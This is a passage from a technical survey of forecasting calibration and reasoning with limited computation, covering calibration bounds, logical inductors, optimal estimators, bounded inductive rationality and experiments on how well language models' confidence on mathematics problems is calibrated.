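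The exponent stood for more than two decades, until *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) lowered it by an unspecified amount. In their method, the forecaster cancels old errors with deliberately inaccurate forecasts. For example, if the forecaster's past forecasts of 40% have been too low and the next claim has a 30% chance, the forecaster can give it 40% to reduce the accumulated error.

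A game on a row of cells determines which errors to build up. One player points to an empty cell. The other removes any minus signs to its left and any plus signs to its right, then puts a plus or minus sign in the cell. The signs stand for errors that the forecaster has not yet cancelled. A strategy that leaves few signs yields a forecaster with low calibration error.

In *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. At 10,000 rounds this lowers the old $T^{2/3}$ figure by only about 3%, and halving that figure would take around $10^{81}$ rounds. Their proof relies on the minimax theorem, so it does not supply an efficient forecaster. Zhang's forecaster runs in polynomial time, with an exponent below 2/3 by an unspecified amount, but it needs on the order of $T^{7/2}\log T$ steps,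 or about $10^{15}$ for 10,000 rounds.

Any forecaster's worst-case error also has a proven lower bound. Dagan and colleagues constructed an adversary that forces an expected error of order at least $T^{0.54389}$, or about 150 at 10,000 rounds, even though it doesn't react to the forecasts. The best possible exponent therefore lies between 0.544 and 0.663, so a much better forecaster than the known ones could still exist.

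### Distance to calibration

Part of the difficulty is that calibration error can jump when forecasts barely change. If a forecaster gives 50% to 100 true claims and 100 false ones, its calibration error is zero. If it instead gives the true claims 49.9% and the false ones 50.1%, the error is about 100, although each forecast has moved by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Błasiok and colleagues proposed a measure without such jumps in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). It is the smallest total change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated:

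$$\mathrm{CalDist} = \min_q \sum_{t\le T} |p_t-q_t|,$$

where q ranges over all perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts for the same outcomes. In the example, the distance is at most 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. They also connect the measure to continuous tests. The largest error on any test of bounded slope gives the best possible approximation to the distance, up to a square.

Qiao and Zheng proved in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) that a forecaster can keep the expected distance to the order of $\sqrt T$, but finding their forecaster means solving a game of doubly exponential size. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*, replaced it with a deterministic algorithm of a few lines:

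1. Allow only the forecasts 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, and keep a tally for each, starting at 0.
2. Find two neighbouring forecasts such that the lower one's tally is at most 0 and the upper one's is at least 0. Such a pair always exists, because the tally at 0 can never become positive and the tally at 1 can never become negative.
3. Announce either of the two.
4. Once the outcome is known, assign the round to the upper forecast if the claim was true and to the lower one if it was false. Add that forecast minus the outcome to its tally.

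The tallies describe an imaginary forecaster who sees each outcome before choosing between the two neighbours. Every update pushes a tally back towards zero or across it, so no tally is ever further than 1 from zero. The imaginary forecaster's total calibration error is therefore at most m + 1, and its distance to calibration is no larger. The real forecasts differ from the imaginary ones by at most 1/m each. The real forecaster's distance is then at most

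$$\frac{T}{m} + m + 1,$$

which is $2\sqrt T+1$ when $m=\sqrt T$. For 10,000 rounds, the bound is 201, or about 2% a round, on every possible sequence of outcomes. The best known lower limit, also from Qiao and Zheng, is of order $T^{1/3}$, so there may still be room for improvement.

### Tests that read the claims

This algorithm doesn't use the content of the claims, so a program with no mathematical knowledge can keep its forecasts within 2% of perfect calibration, on average, over 10,000 mathematical claims. Weather forecasts made without any knowledge of the weather can be just as well calibrated. Calibration is evidence of a forecaster's knowledge only if the tests take account of what the forecasts are about.

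Foster and Vohra give an example of why checking calibration may take many tests. If the outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on the odd rounds and on the even rounds. But it is not calibrated on the rounds that follow two zeros, where the outcome is always 1. They also report a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that some randomised forecasting scheme is calibrated on the rounds selected by every rule a computer program can apply. Like the theorems about logical inductors, this one holds only after some unspecified point.

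A forecaster is multicalibrated if it is calibrated at once on every group in a chosen, finite collection, where each group serves as a test. For mathematics, the groups might include claims about primes, claims with short statements and claims that resemble a known theorem. Dagan and colleagues explain that much of the interest in multicalibration comes from algorithmic fairness, where the groups are groups of people.

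Defensive forecasting needs almost no change to handle such tests. Vovk and colleagues let each test depend on a description x of the case as well as on the forecast, so $I_j(p)$ becomes $I_j(p,x)$. The gambler's order is still a continuous function of p, so the forecaster can find a price at which the order is zero.

Overlapping groups weaken the earlier bound, because many tests can apply to the same claim. With J tests, the squared errors can grow by J each round, so an error can reach $\sqrt{JT}$. For 100 tests and 10,000 rounds, this is 1,000, or 10% a round. A gambler who bets more heavily on the tests with the largest errors does better. If the order is

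$$S_n(p)=\sum_j \big(e^{\eta E_j}-e^{-\eta E_j}\big)\,I_j(p,x_n)$$

with a suitable η, the standard analysis of exponential weights gives a bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln(2J)}$ on every error. For 100 tests it is about 326, or 3.3% a round, and for a million tests about 539, or 5.4%. The number of tests matters little for the error, but the forecaster still has to run them all.

Outcome indistinguishability is another way to describe the same goal. A tester receives the claim x, the forecast p, and either the true outcome y or a fake outcome $\tilde y$ that is 1 with probability p. The forecasts are indistinguishable from the truth if no tester in the chosen collection accepts one kind of outcome noticeably more often than the other. To succeed on the remote digits of π, a tester would have to distinguish them from rolls of a ten-sided die.

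If A(x, p, b) is the tester's chance of accepting when shown outcome b, then

$$\mathbb{E}[A(x,p,y)]-\mathbb{E}[A(x,p,\tilde y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(A(x,p,1)-A(x,p,0)\big)(y-p)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the error on a calibration test with weight A(x, p, 1) − A(x, p, 0). Fooling a collection of testers is therefore the same as being calibrated on the corresponding tests. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) argues that the classical notion of calibration needs rethinking to be robust and efficient to compute. Its open problems include generated content and forecasts with many possible outcomes.

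### The price of breadth and of late answers

Some guarantees concern accuracy instead of calibration. A forecaster's regret is its total loss minus that of the best forecaster in a comparison class. Suppose the class consists of N programs, and a forecast p loses |p − y| when the outcome is y.

A standard method gives every program a weight of 1 and forecasts the weighted average of their forecasts. After each round, it multiplies each program's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\times\,\text{loss}}$. The total weight at the end is at least the best program's own weight, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ if that program has lost $L^*$. If the forecaster loses ℓ on a round, the total weight shrinks by a factor of at most $e^{-\eta\ell+\eta^2/8}$. Comparing the two gives

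$$\text{Regret}\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}\ =\ \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}\qquad\text{for}\quad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}}.$$

There are about $2.5\times10^{30}$ programs of up to 100 bits, and the natural logarithm of this number is only 70. Competing with all of them for 10,000 rounds therefore costs a regret of at most about 590, or 6% a round. Here are the bounds for three class sizes:

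| Programs in the class | Regret a round, immediate answers | Regret a round, answers 100 rounds late | Program runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 19% | 10⁷ |
| 1 million | 2.6% | 26% | 10¹⁰ |
| All programs of up to 100 bits | 5.9% | 59% | 2.5 × 10³⁴ |

A computer that ran a billion billion programs a second would take about 800 million years for the last row. The forecaster needs surprisingly little data to find the best of $10^{30}$ programs, but it has no general way to avoid running them.

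The late answers in the third column also weaken the guarantee considerably. If each answer arrives 100 rounds late, the forecaster can run 100 copies of the method in turn, so that each copy learns the answer to its last claim before it forecasts again. Each copy handles 100 of the 10,000 claims and has a regret of up to 59, so their total regret can reach about 5,900. This guarantee is worthless, because a forecaster who always answers 50% loses exactly 0.5 a round, or 5,000 in total, without running any programs.

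The worst case can occur. If the claims come in blocks of 100 and every claim in a block has the same truth value, as in the cluster example, 10,000 claims provide only 100 separate answers to learn from. The loss may be much smaller than the bound when the answers vary more.

The square root comes from the choice of loss. For squared error, a suitable way of combining the programs has a regret of at most $\tfrac12\ln N$, however many rounds there are. This is 35 for the 100-bit programs, or 0.35% a round over 10,000 rounds. For the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* proves a similar bound for its idealised predictor, equal to the program's length in bits times ln 2, plus a constant. Even fewer rounds are then needed to reach a low average regret. But if answers arrive 100 rounds late, the 100 copies could together have a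 squared-error regret of 3,500, or 35% a round, which is more than the 25% a round that a constant forecast of 50% loses.

Delay also weakens the guarantee for the simple algorithm for distance to calibration. If 100 copies each handle 100 claims, each copy can have a distance of up to 21, for a total of up to 2,100. This raises the upper bound from 2% a round to 21%.

### Many outcomes at once

With yes/no claims, the forecaster can quickly find a number at which the gambler's order is zero by repeatedly halving an interval. With d possible outcomes, a forecast is a list of d probabilities, and there is no comparable shortcut. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* proves that a safe forecast still exists when the outcomes are vectors, but that doesn't make it easy to compute. According to *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022), procedures for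 weak calibration can find fixed points of arbitrary continuous functions, which is a hard problem in many dimensions.

Hazan and Kakade (2012) proved a hardness result for weak calibration in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*. Suppose that for some constant c > 0 and every precision ε > 0, an algorithm achieved an average weak calibration error of $\varepsilon^c$ in a total running time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Then a randomised program could solve every problem in the class PPAD in polynomial time, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. PPAD includes the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

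The proof uses the calibrated forecaster to find such an equilibrium. The forecaster predicts what both players will do, and each player then chooses a nearly optimal reply to the forecast of the other's move. To be calibrated, the forecasts must on average match the play that results from them. A forecast that matches the resulting play is close to an equilibrium.

The result matters when a forecaster must give joint probabilities to many mathematical claims, since 20 claims have about a million combinations of truth values. It does not apply to yes/no forecasts, for which d is fixed. Forecasting the claims one at a time therefore avoids the problem, but the forecasts may then violate the logical relations between the claims.

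Checking forecasts can also be hard. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that auditing forecasts, which means finding a test they fail, is closely connected to learning. Decision calibration is a version of calibration meant for people who act on forecasts. If certain random systems of logical equations are hard to refute, no algorithm can audit for decision calibration in time polynomial in the number of outcomes.

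### Tests that fast forecasters fail

Calibration is one of many ways to test a forecaster. A theorem by Sandroni covers any test that gives a verdict after finitely many rounds and has probability at least 1 − ε of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. It shows that, for each such test, some forecaster with no knowledge at all also passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence. But the theorem doesn't limit that forecaster's computing time.

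Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, showed that limiting the forecaster's running time changes the result. The earlier report version, Fortnow and Vohra (2006), gives three results, all for tests that with high probability pass a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. The first is that if forecasters run in time t(n), where n is the number of rounds, a test that takes only a polynomial factor longer can fail all of them, for large enough n, on one fixed sequence. Much like Dawid's adversary, the proof builds a sequence in which the forecaster gave each outcome a probability of at most one half, so after ten rounds it has given the sequence so far a probability below one in a thousand.

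The second test runs in linear time. It reads the outcomes as the digits of a number m followed by a list of its prime factors. If the list is correct and the forecaster gave it a probability below ε once m was known, the forecaster fails. Someone who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, because events they give a probability below ε rarely happen. A forecaster who passes on every sequence must give the correct factors of every m a probability of at least ε. Drawing about 1/ε lists from its forecasts would then probably reveal the factors, so the forecaster could factor any number efficiently. Researchers doubt that this is possible, and many encryption systems depend on factoring being hard. The third test also runs in linear time. To pass it on every sequence, a forecaster must be able to solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial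 amount of memory and unlimited time.

A forecaster who gives 50% to each unknown digit of the factors may be perfectly calibrated and still fail the factoring test, because the test penalises not knowing an answer that is easy to check but hard to find.

A similar argument shows that no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time. Suppose one could. For each n, take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. A fast program could determine whether each sentence is true by computing its price, so the price of the nth sentence on day n would have to approach 1 when the sentence is true and 0 when it is false. This is impossible, because the sentence is false whenever that price is near 1 and true whenever it is near 0. A practical forecaster must therefore miss some of the patterns that a logical inductor eventually learns.

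## Other formal theories of reasoning with limited computation

According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory of logical inductors gives neither an upper bound on what a reasoner with limited resources can achieve nor usable estimates of how much computation a task needs. Other theories provide some of what is missing by changing which questions the reasoner faces, which competitors it is compared with, or what counts as success, but each lacks something that logical inductors have.

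### Why no program can be fully coherent

Mercier and colleagues proved that no program can compute coherent probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic, so some such loss is unavoidable. If a program could, it could also go through the sentences in order and add each one or its negation to a list, keeping the joint probability of the list positive. At least one of the two choices always works, and the program can find one by calculating both joint probabilities accurately enough to confirm that one is positive. The resulting list would be computable and consistent, contain every theorem, and decide every sentence, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

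Settling for lower bounds that rise towards the true probabilities doesn't help, because a lower bound on the probability of "not φ" gives an upper bound on the probability of φ. Together, the rising lower bound and the falling upper bound would determine the probability of φ.

Mercier and colleagues construct probabilities that a program can compute in the limit. They go through the sentences and accept each one unless it conflicts with the axioms and the sentences already accepted. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and all others get 0, and a weighted average of several such assignments gives probabilities in between. A program can guess these values and correct its guesses, but nobody can tell when it has made its last correction. Mercier and colleagues find this unsatisfying because statisticians who rely on large-sample results usually have some idea of how fast their estimates converge.

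Their paper doesn't discuss logical induction, but its theorem applies to logical inductors too. A logical inductor's prices on any day are computable, so they can never be fully coherent. Only the limiting prices are fully coherent, so the complaint about unknown rates also applies to logical inductors.

### Optimal estimates for random questions

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines seeing a car with the number plate 7614829. A friend offers 10 to 1 odds that the number is not prime. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime, but this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Those checks exclude many composite numbers but no large primes, so they multiply the chance that it is prime by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 22%. Betting on prime at these odds looks good, although the number is composite (271 × 28,099).

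Kosoy makes such estimates precise by drawing the questions at random. For each size k, a probability distribution draws a question x with a correct answer f(x), equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. A program P that runs in time polynomial in k is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other such program Q,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k).$$

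In the simplest version, ε(k) eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k.

This condition implies a form of unbiasedness. Let S be a fast test that gives each question a weight between −1 and 1, and suppose the average of (P − f)S is δ. Replacing P with P − δS would reduce the mean squared error by at least δ². Since P is optimal, δ² is at most ε, so the bias on this test is at most √ε.

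Calibration follows too. If a share α of the questions get estimates between a and b, the frequency of "yes" among them is within $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$ of that range, for some error term ε of the same kind. If ε were 0.0001 and α were 4%, the frequency could be at most five percentage points outside the range. But the theory doesn't specify how large ε is at any particular k.

For some questions, the best answer a fast program can give is provably about 50%, under a standard assumption in cryptography. Suppose g is a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but hard to invert, and x and y are random strings of bits. A program sees only g(x) and y, and must estimate the probability that the number of positions where both x and y have a 1 is odd. No fast program does noticeably better than always answering 50%.

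Proving that an estimator is optimal usually means proving that no fast program can beat it, which is hard. Kosoy avoids this difficulty in two existence theorems, with a more forgiving error term. One covers every problem of this kind, but the estimator needs a short stored string for each size, which may be impossible to compute. The other covers problems for which a fast program can generate random questions with approximately unbiased answers. In the example above, such a program draws x and y, computes g(x) and records the answer. The estimator then works as follows:

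1. Generate $l^4$ questions with answers, where l is a limit on program length that grows slowly with k.
2. Run every program of up to l bits on these questions, with a time limit.
3. Choose the program with the lowest squared error and run it on the new question.

For l = 20, this means about two million programs and 160,000 questions, or about $3.4\times10^{11}$ runs. The procedure is polynomial if l grows like the logarithm of k, but 20 bits is only two or three characters of text.

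The theory of optimal estimators can't handle the remote digits of π if there is only one question for each k, such as whether digit number Ack(k, k) is a 7. A constant estimate of 10% is not optimal, because for each k either a program that always answers 0 or one that always answers 1 does better, depending on whether the digit is a 7. An optimal estimator would have to be nearly right for every large k, so none exists if no fast program can predict these digits. By contrast, a logical inductor's price tends to 10% if the digits are pseudorandom.

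Kosoy also doubts that probabilities for some individual mathematical statements are meaningful. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime can be settled in a known amount of time, but a bet that there are no odd perfect numbers might never be settled. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors.)

### Learning a pattern that leaves much open

Suppose that in a sequence of bits, every second bit repeats the one before it, while the others follow no pattern a program could learn. A good forecaster should still learn to predict the repeated bits. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents such a rule by the set of all probability distributions over infinite sequences that obey it. An incomplete model is a convex set of distributions, meaning that the set contains every mixture of any two of its members. Another example is the set of distributions in which a noisy sensor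 reports 0, 1 or 2, each with a probability of at least 10%.

Kosoy's main theorem is that, under a mild technical condition, for any countable list of incomplete models there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true distribution satisfies. The true distribution may be arbitrarily complicated and may even depend on the forecasts.

The proof generalises the market of a logical inductor. Each model gets a set of gamblers whose bets are profitable if the model is true, and the forecaster sets prices that limit every gambler's profit, much as LIA does for traders. If the forecasts kept departing from a true model, its gamblers would make unlimited profits, so the forecasts must converge to it.

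The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy does not analyse the forecaster's running time. The theorem also concerns sequences of observations, so it gives no method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or disproved them.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* gives an explicit bound for a narrower class of incomplete models. Solomonoff's original predictor, which mixes all programs and gives short ones more weight, can fail even on the rule about repeated bits. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the unrestricted bits, and showed that it then gives the correct value a probability well below 1 at infinitely many of the repeated bits.

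The new version relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether a randomised program outputs 1 with probability above a given threshold, even if the program uses the same oracle. When the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids paradoxes like that of χ, the sentence about its own price.

Consider a model that gives computable lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is 1. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the predictor's forecast on round t and the allowed range. If the true distribution satisfies the model, then

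$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Big] \le \frac{(K+C)\ln 2}{2},$$

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the bounds, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the model.

The proof compares the predictor with a rival that copies its forecasts but moves any that fall outside the allowed range to the nearest end of that range. A program with access to the oracle can do this, so the rival is already in the predictor's mixture. The predictor's total logarithmic loss can therefore exceed the rival's by at most (K + C) ln 2. Each forecast that falls outside the range by d adds at least 2d² more to the predictor's expected loss than to the rival's, which gives the bound.

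If K + C is 1,000 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than ten percentage points is at most about 35,000 over the whole infinite sequence. For joint forecasts of the next m bits, the bound is roughly m times larger, much as late answers increased the regret bounds for efficient forecasters. The paper also proves that, for some choice of optimal predictor, a program can reconstruct every hypothesis in the mixture from the predictor's probabilities.

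None of this gives a better logical inductor. The simplest reflective oracles known are computable only in the limit, so no program can run the predictor. Even with an oracle and immediate feedback, the bound limits how many bad forecasts occur but not when they occur.

### Judging hypotheses by the rewards they promise

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, judge a reasoner by its choices instead of its probabilities. On each round, an agent chooses one of several options, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. It never learns what the other options would have paid. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option on each round and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

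- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good evidence against it. The agent tests the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total reward on these tests must fall further and further below the total promised.

Suppose that on round $t$ the agent can take either a sure payment of $x_t$ or a bet that pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises $x_t$. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average when the agent tests this hypothesis, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument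 works for any promise below 0.5.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach or exceed the larger of $x_t$ and 0.5, and its average reward must not fall below its average estimate in the long run. If the digits are unpredictable, the agent can meet both requirements only by taking the bet when $x_t$ is below 0.5 and the sure payment when it is above 0.5, on all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

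The theory also handles options whose rewards depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose option A pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. A reasoner that knew what it would choose would always prefer the other option. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose A almost always, because a hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of 0.5 is correct whenever the agent follows it. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that choosing options by their expected reward under a logical inductor's probabilities fails because it is hard to say what would happen if the agent chose differently.

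They construct such an agent by running an auction on every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance, so that it can eventually afford another test.

The auction takes far less computation than LIA's search for prices. If every hypothesis runs in time of order g(t), the auction can run in time g(t)q(t), where q grows as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, except in trivial cases, no agent that covers all hypotheses computable in time of order g(t) can itself run in time of order g(t).

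The allowances determine how fast the agent learns. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, hypothesis i receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ on round n. After 10,000 rounds, the allowances total about 16. No hypothesis can go into debt, so the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most about 16 in total, or 0.0016 a round. But hypothesis 100 has received less than 0.001 by then. It would need about $10^{2171}$ rounds to save enough to bid 0.5 from its allowance alone, though it could earn money sooner if rival bids were low enough.

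Allowances of $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ also satisfy the conditions of the proof. They cut the wait to about 6 million rounds but raise the limit on overestimation after 10,000 rounds to 0.033 per round. An auction that runs quickly can therefore learn extremely slowly, and the theorems about rewards set no upper bound on how long learning takes.

Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could also guarantee coherence. They say that in practice no one could use a theory to determine what odds to accept on a single claim such as Goldbach's conjecture.

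### Starting from independence

Mathematicians estimate single quantities, usually by treating unknown facts as independent until they find a reason not to. Christiano, Neyman and Xu tried to make this precise in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They proposed a heuristic estimator, a program that would take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments and return an estimate. If no argument connects X and Y, it would estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. Further arguments can raise or lower the estimate.

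Consider the number of twin primes below a million, meaning pairs n and n + 2 that are both prime. A number near x is prime with a chance of about 1/ln x. If the two numbers were independent, the expected number of pairs would be

$$\int_2^{10^6} \frac{dx}{(\ln x)^2} \approx 6{,}247.$$

But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even. The chance that both are odd is therefore 1/2, not the 1/4 that independence implies, which doubles the estimate. For divisibility by 3, independence gives a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that 3 divides neither number. The correct chance is 1/3, because n must leave a remainder of 2, so the estimate falls by a quarter. Other primes give smaller corrections:

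| Argument added | Multiply by | Estimated number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | about 0.966 | 8,248 |

The true number is 8,169, so the final estimate is only 1% too high. But the first correction, though valid, more than doubled the error. Someone who chose which arguments to supply could therefore push the estimate in the direction they wanted.

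The presumption can also fail when nobody has selected the arguments. In the number-plate example, one could raise the probability that the number is prime for each prime up to its square root that doesn't divide it. A large number that passes all these checks is certainly prime, but the result would be only about 89%, because the calculation treats divisibility by different primes as independent, which is not quite true.

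Christiano, Neyman and Xu list properties that a good heuristic estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and estimating a sum as the sum of its terms' estimates. They did not find an estimator with all the properties they wanted. Their main open problem is whether it is possible to accept sound uses of the presumption of independence without also accepting spurious arguments.

The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where this work began, hopes to apply similar reasoning to neural networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), its researchers Wu and Hilton estimated how often small language models produce outputs too rare to find by ordinary random sampling. One method fitted a probability distribution to the models' internal numbers and extrapolated from it. This method outperformed ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling,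 which searches for inputs that produce the rare output.

### How the theories compare

| Theory | Guarantee | Finite-time bound? | Running time | Applies to a single sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inductors | No efficient trader exploits the prices | No general deadline for learning | Computable, but LIA is far too slow to use | Only in the limit |
| Coherent probabilities (Mercier and colleagues) | Every theorem has probability 1 | No | Computable only in the limit | Yes |
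| Optimal polynomial-time estimators (Kosoy) | Nearly the lowest squared error of any fast program on random questions | No | Polynomial, sometimes with stored strings that may be uncomputable | No |
| Incomplete models (Kosoy) | Forecasts converge to every true model on a list | No | Not analysed | No |
| *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* | Limited total squared error for each true model with computable bounds | Yes, on total error, but not on when errors occur | Needs an oracle that no program can replace | No |
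| Bounded inductive rationality (Oesterheld and colleagues) | Average reward eventually matches what reliable hypotheses promise | Only on overestimation, for the auction | Slightly longer than the hypotheses take | No |
| Heuristic estimators | None proved for the general proposal | No | Depends on the estimator and the arguments | Yes, by design |

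## Experiments on language models' probabilities for mathematical claims

None of these theories has yet produced a general-purpose forecaster for mathematics, but language models already give probabilities for mathematical claims, which researchers can compare with the truth. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first train a base model to predict existing text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

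### How researchers measure a model's confidence

Most experiments measure a model's confidence that its own answer is right. Researchers obtain this number in three ways:

- **Token probability.** For a multiple-choice question, they read off the probability that the model gives to the token "A", "B", "C" or "D".
- **Sampled confidence.** They ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears.
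- **Stated confidence.** They ask the model to write a number, such as 80%, next to its answer.

Much of this work starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which found that base models' token probabilities are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts N answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

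$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{average confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\,\big|,$$

where $N_b$ is the number of answers in band b. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 90% and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half 60% and gets 60% right. Its error is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1.

### Sampled confidence on mathematics problems

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 650 tests of sampled confidence on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets were mathematical. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mainly competition-level problems. The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 responses to each question.

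Nakkiran and colleagues grouped responses by meaning before counting them. If 35 of a model's 50 responses to a question give the answer 12, however they word it, the model's answer is 12 and its confidence is 70%. They call a model semantically calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level.

Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they had to answer immediately, in a word or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can therefore be well calibrated on problems it mostly gets wrong, because its samples disagree with one another about as often as they should.

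Base models became poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering. On the competition-level problems, Qwen3-14B-Base had a calibration error of 0.03 or less for immediate answers and about 0.20 after reasoning. The models were underconfident after reasoning. For example, if each chain of reasoning has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer and the wrong answers are scattered, the right answer is almost always the most common one, so accuracy is near 100% while confidence is only 60%.

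Many of the models with further training were miscalibrated too, usually through overconfidence. With step-by-step reasoning, they tended to be underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder ones. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers had both learned by predicting text. They were better calibrated than the third version, which developers had also trained with a different objective, based on preferences between pairs of answers.

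### Why predicting text may produce calibrated answers

Base models are trained to predict tokens, with no explicit objective for confidence in a final answer. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that calibration arises because a miscalibrated model could easily be adjusted to make better predictions.

Training penalises a model by −ln p when it gave probability p to the text that actually followed. Suppose that on a large group of questions a model's top answer has 70% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. We could multiply the probability of every response with that answer by 9/14, or about 0.643, and then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The top answer's share falls from 70% to 60%, and the average penalty falls by

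$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its average penalty. The adjustment may depend only on the model's confidence in its top answer. They also prove that, with this penalty, a calibration error of ε means some such adjustment would lower the average penalty by at least 2ε². If no such adjustment could lower it by more than 0.001 after training, the calibration error is therefore at most about 2.2%.

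The argument then needs two more steps, which the paper does not fully prove. The paper assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, and it argues that these adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers.

The second step is difficult because a model writes one token at a time. To make an answer less likely, it has to change its first token according to where that token tends to lead. If g is the chance of ending with the top answer after a given start, the model must multiply the probability of that start by 0.643g + (1 − g) and then rescale. In an invented example, the top answer is 12, and a response begins with either "12" or "The":

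| First token | Probability before | Chance of ending with 12 | Multiplier | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 40% | 100% | 0.643 | 34% |
| "The" | 60% | 50% | 0.821 | 66% |

After "The", the model must also lower the chance of ending with 12 from 50% to 39%. The overall confidence in 12 is then 34% + 66% × 39%, or 60%, as intended. A model can make this change only if it has a good estimate of g from the start.

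Such an estimate is plausible when the model answers a question at once. In a long calculation, however, the first words reveal little about the final number, and the model reasons because it cannot predict the result. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect calibration in long calculations, or after reinforcement learning, which replaces the penalty −ln p with a reward.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, using GSM8K and three styles of answer. They added a small set of trainable weights to each model and trained the modified model to immediately give the same spread of answers that the original gave in 50 samples. Models that learned this task well were also well calibrated. Calibration was poor when models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The test does not use the correct answers, so it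 can help predict where a model will be calibrated before anyone checks its answers.

### Comparison with a theorem about all efficient tests

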